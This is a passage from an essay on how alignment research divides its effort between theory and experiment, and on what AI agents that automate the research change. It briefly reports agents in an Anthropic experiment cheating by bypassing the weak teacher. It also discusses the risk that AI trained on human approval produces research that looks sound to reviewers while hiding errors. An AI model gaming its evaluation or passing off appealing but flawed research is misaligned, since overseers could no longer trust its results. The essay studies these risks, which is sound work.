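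The stealth example gives limited support to the case for theory, because Overholser was applying mature physics to a new problem. Alignment theory has no equations that give a model's aims as a function of its training, so its theorists still have to discover the equivalent of that physics. The example does show how much can depend on an engineer reading the right theoretical paper, which is a reason to keep engineers and theorists in contact.

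Participants also listed inventions that came before the relevant theory. Nicolas Appert invented canning about 50 years before germ theory could explain it, and steam engines preceded thermodynamics by about a century. One participant replied that understanding mainly lets people succeed on the first attempt, since someone who knows nothing about germs may not think of boiling the can. Another observed that these inventors could recover from mistakes, citing an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory that killed five people.

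This part of the history applies best to alignment. If researchers can fail many times on systems too weak to do serious damage, they can work by trial and error, as Appert did, and leave the explanation for later. But they need a theory or a reliable way to extrapolate from weaker systems, as Fermi had, if a method has to work the first time someone applies it to a much more capable system. So *a* in the formula would be low for work on present models and higher for methods intended for superintelligence.

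### What patents show

A systematic count would be better evidence than famous inventions, which are easy to select to suit an argument. *The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) provides one for inventions in general, tracing citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. It measures each patent's distance from research, as Clancy explains in *How useful is science*. A patent that cites a research article has distance 1. A patent that cites no article but cites a distance-1 patent has distance 2, and so on along the shortest chain.

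According to *Beyond Patents* in Issues in Science and Technology, Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 61 percent of patents link back to an earlier research article, and that 80 percent of research articles with at least one citation link forward to a later patent. The links are mostly indirect, typically two to four steps. Watzinger and Schnitzer later found that patents closer to science tend to be more valuable, according to Clancy. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger 2024) uses this distance from science to estimate the "science premium", partly in response to a common view in the technology sector that valuable inventions come from applied engineering and users.

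The 80 percent figure is weak evidence against the view that most research is useless. It leaves out articles that nobody cited. An article can also be linked to a patent without having helped anyone invent anything, because chains of citations spread quickly. If ten later articles cite each article, and none of them overlap, an article connects to 1,110 others within three steps. Even if patents cite only one article in 500, there is an 89 percent chance that a patent cites at least one of those.

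Patent citations are an imperfect record of influence. They serve mainly to establish what is legally new, so they can include papers the inventor never read and omit ideas that mattered. The association between science and patent value may also arise because the best-run companies both read more papers and file better patents.

Ahmadpoor and Jones's results suggest that inventors draw on work with no immediate application, often through several intermediaries, so products should not be expected to cite every useful paper directly. The larger difficulty in applying these results to alignment is that the study compared published research with invention, not theory with experiment. Most research articles report experiments or observations, so the results do not suggest that a field needs more theorists.

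Someone could apply the same measure to alignment by finding the shortest chain of citations from each method in use to a conceptual work. MONA would have a distance of 1, since Farquhar and colleagues credit Christiano's essay. The measure would miss ideas that spread through conversation, but it would be less selective than a handful of well-known successes. It would also need a comparison, such as the distance from each method to a randomly chosen set of forum posts.

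### Readers, newcomers and wasted experiments

Discussion can affect the speed of method development even if none of its writers would become engineers, because experimenters read it. If each of the 592 people outside theory spent an hour a week on posts that turned out to be useless, they would lose as much time as 15 people working full-time, which is more than the labour of all 12 theorists. Nobody has measured how much time experimenters spend this way, and they can stop reading a bad post after a paragraph. Still, the time spent reading discussion is probably a bigger concern than the time spent writing it. Better filtering would save that reading time, but moving the theorists to engineering would not, because people outside the theory groups write most forum posts.

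The same reading helps to train newcomers. According to MATS, the most important skill that candidates lack may be "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions and scope a project sensibly. Its interviewees also wanted researchers who can think about which dangers are plausible, which agendas address them and what those agendas assume. Much of the writing on these questions is discussion, and a trainee who has read none of it will find it hard to judge whether an experiment matters. But trainees also need practice with large codebases, and a three-month fellowship leaves little time for both. Interviewees considered three months too short even to tell whether someone can work independently.

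Writing up findings can also keep other teams from having to rediscover them. Kenton and colleagues reported that their critics won debates by writing at length until the team imposed a word limit. A team that reads this can skip the runs it would have needed to find it out. Suppose three other teams would each have spent two person-months on those runs. If the explanation took a week to write and each team an hour to read, it would save about six person-months for little more than a week's work.

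Companies' failure to publish what they learn may hold the field back more than discussion does. A commenter on *PSA* wrote that engineers who make production models more honest learn a lot about supervising capable systems but unfortunately don't publish it. In such cases, more writing by engineers would speed up method development. However, people can still rediscover ideas already posted on forums, because an idea in an old post with an unhelpful title may be harder to find than to think of again.

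Discussion could help most by stopping people from running the wrong experiments. The 12 theorists would save as much time as they use if they saved each of the other 592 people about five working days a year. They could also save that much on a single project. If 60 people were about to spend a year on an approach that could not work, and the theorists persuaded 12 of them to do something useful instead, that would save 12 person-years.

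It is hard to find a clear example of discussion steering experimenters away from an unpromising approach. Google DeepMind's team changed its mind about sparse autoencoders by comparing them with simple alternatives on practical tasks, though an essay might have warned the team that accurate reconstruction and practical usefulness are different things. Discussion can also misdirect experimenters, when a persuasive essay makes an unpromising approach popular. If experimenters wrote a short case for each large project, including the result that would count as failure, critics could object before the work starts. Writing it would take only a day or two.

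## Does AI that runs experiments change which work is scarce?

If AI agents can write the code and run the experiments, alignment research may soon have enough engineers but too few people who can choose good problems and judge results. Suppose a ten-week project spends seven weeks on coding and experiments and three on choosing the question and interpreting the results. If agents do the coding and experiments ten times faster, the project takes 3.7 weeks, and choosing the question and interpreting the results take up 81 percent of that time instead of 30 percent.

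However, agents may also learn to do conceptual work. Arb Research's 2025 review quotes the leaders of three large AI companies, who give dates between mid-2027 and 2035 for fully automating AI research. If agents master conceptual work by then, the shortage could end before a theorist who starts training now has produced much.

Experiments that are easy to run may also partly replace good judgement. If they replace it as in the earlier formula for progress, making them easier to run speeds up progress but leaves the best division of effort unchanged. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that agents could test so many ideas that they would need little "research taste". People would then be needed mainly to make sure the results can be trusted. New ideas may not be scarce now either. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they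 have far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

An Anthropic article summarises an experiment in training a strong model with a weak one as its teacher. In a week, two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97 percent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the copies' best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer.

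### Agents with a score to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents fix ten failures in small open models, one at a time. The failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

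Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and posted its score to a shared forum. The rules did not allow agents to copy behaviour from a stronger model or to train on benchmark data.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

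(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43 percent, although the ordinary average is 63 percent. A method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks scores zero. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

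Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which is encouraging but far from a test on superhuman systems.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose ideas for seven of the failures, and they produced 30 in total. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long would cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the GPUs, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

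Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability. An afternoon of testing might have changed that. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts. If chance typically moves a score by 3 points and all 150 methods are equally good, the winner will look about 8 points better than it is. Anthropic's most striking figures, 85 percent of the deception gap for the agents and 20 percent for people, compare the agents' winning methods with the average human idea. The agents led the best human idea on deception by 20 percent.

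Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that agents may not need an experienced researcher to choose their starting point. But all the agents read the same survey of human research, which means that much of the human thinking went into the experiment before it began. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods built on one published technique. In a single trial without the survey, agents closed 21 percent of the gap instead of 29.

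People had also identified the ten failures and built benchmarks for them. An agent cannot improve its score on a failure that nobody has noticed, or on one so rare that no test captures it. The paper's narrower title describes the result better than the title of the team's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

Such work nonetheless requires less and less human effort. Earlier in the year, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented another agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. However, all three projects involved Anthropic's fellowship programme, so they do not independently confirm one another.

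### Agents with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, without giving it a score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model that works with tables. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time to write its own paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

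Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People only fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

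Kirgis and colleagues describe five faults. Three are mainly conceptual, and two concern execution:

| Fault | What happened | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of evidence | The agents dropped hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets | Conceptual |
| Uncreative response to criticism | They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments | Conceptual |
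| Failure to start again | One agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never found a new one, with about 110 hours left | Conceptual |
| Poor use of resources | Both left more than half of their model budget unspent | Execution |
| Ignoring instructions | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit | Execution |

The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents began to have trouble when a test failed and they had to decide what the failure meant. After trying a few signals from inside the tabular model, one agent concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

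AI reviewers gave the agents many of the same objections that human reviewers raised, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents treated both as equally important. This is only weak evidence that AI can already judge research better than it can do it, because both papers were bad and an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders were coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's organisers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, as they acknowledge. However, the organisers released their materials and found most of the same faults when they repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software. They plan to test newer models, and the result could change quickly.

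Both studies used Opus 4.8, so a difference between models cannot explain why the agents did well in one and badly in the other. The standards differed, and beating an untested proposal is easier than satisfying a conference reviewer. But the results also fit the view that agents do well when people can define success in advance, and that defining it is becoming the scarce part of the work.

### Why conceptual work is harder to check

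Carlsmith argued in 2025 that the difficulty of automating research depends largely on how well people can check the results. The easiest tasks to automate have a number to improve, like the ones Chen and colleagues chose. Most empirical alignment research is harder to automate because people have to interpret the experiments, but as in biology or physics, they can test an interpretation with another experiment. Conceptual research, such as a threat model or a strategy for a kind of system that does not exist yet, cannot be tested this way.

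He gives several reasons to expect trouble with conceptual work. Philosophers and futurists disagree for much longer than physicists do, which suggests that people are not very good at judging such work. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing research is good, so it is unclear whose judgement an AI should learn to satisfy. A reader usually knows that a human colleague is trying to get the answer right, while an AI trained on people's approval may have learned to appeal to their biases. Finally, an error in research on making AI more capable may waste a training run, but an error in the argument that a powerful model is safe could lead to a disaster.

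Carlsmith leaves open whether AI will be worse at conceptual work. He finds current models decent at philosophy, and an argument does not have to wait for an experiment to finish. He also expects automated experiments to improve how people check arguments. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether people who miss them can catch them with AI help. He is cautiously optimistic that experiments of the present kind will be enough to build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers, without major conceptual advances.

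A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay points out that a reader can usually confirm an AI's claim that a paper lacks an important idea, but has no way to confirm its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answers that the same difficulty arises when an AI looks for better model designs, so companies will have a strong incentive to solve it. The faults that Kirgis and colleagues found support both points. The agents were doing empirical research and still failed at the thinking it required, and anyone who wants to automate science for profit will have to fix that.

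Another commenter doubts that commercial incentives will be enough. A company can judge its progress on capabilities by revenue and can try again after a failure, but it has no comparable measure of alignment. Carlsmith agrees that capabilities research may well be easier to automate. A third commenter worries about Carlsmith's proposal to train AI on problems that people can check and then test whether it generalises to slightly harder ones. The AI may learn to produce research that looks good to people, and so pass the test on the easier problems but fail on the ones that matter.

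Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, extend this worry to AI systems that are not trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice, so those that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Even correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose that each of five tests has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but if they share a blind spot, all five will miss it once in five. Someone has to work out whether the tests share a blind spot, and agents that share training data may make this more likely. Bowkis and colleagues also list choosing which research directions to fund as a task that people supervise badly.

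Their argument is a better reason to value conceptual work than a general shortage of ideas. As experiments become easier to run, people have to interpret many more of them, and one mistaken interpretation can affect hundreds of results.

### Machine-written posts on forums

Language models have also made essays easier to write. According to Gwern in *LLM acceptable use policy*, LessWrong adopted its first policy on LLM writing on 24 March 2025. It required authors to add significant value to anything a model had written. In the comments on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, a reader asked why the site should refuse a machine-written post that was as good as a human one. The reply was that the machine-written posts people actually submitted were much worse on average.

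Other evidence is anecdotal. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member describes reading moderators' comments to learn the rules and being surprised by how many posts they had rejected as machine-written or probably machine-written. LessWrong's moderators later announced stricter enforcement, with software rejecting even established users' posts if a detector gave them too high a score for machine writing.

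This suggests there are enough such posts to be a burden, but it does not show how many there are. LessWrong does not appear to have published submission and rejection figures for 2025 or 2026, and its policy covers every subject on the site, so the growth in poor alignment writing is unknown.

Moderators at SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, have also struggled with the volume of writing about AI. The server stopped accepting most papers on AI topics for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, as its director Cohen (2026) explains. The pause covered both tests of AI models and theories about the future of AI. Because it applied to papers about AI regardless of who or what wrote them, it is only indirect evidence of machine-written work.

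If moderators reject most poor posts, the published discussion need not get worse, but the moderators have more to read. Suppose a forum receives 100 posts a week and accepts 20, and language models then add 400 poor ones a week. At five minutes per post, the moderators' work rises from about 8 hours a week to 42, and readers still see the same 20 posts. Detectors can reduce that work, but they estimate whether a language model wrote a post, not whether its argument is sound.
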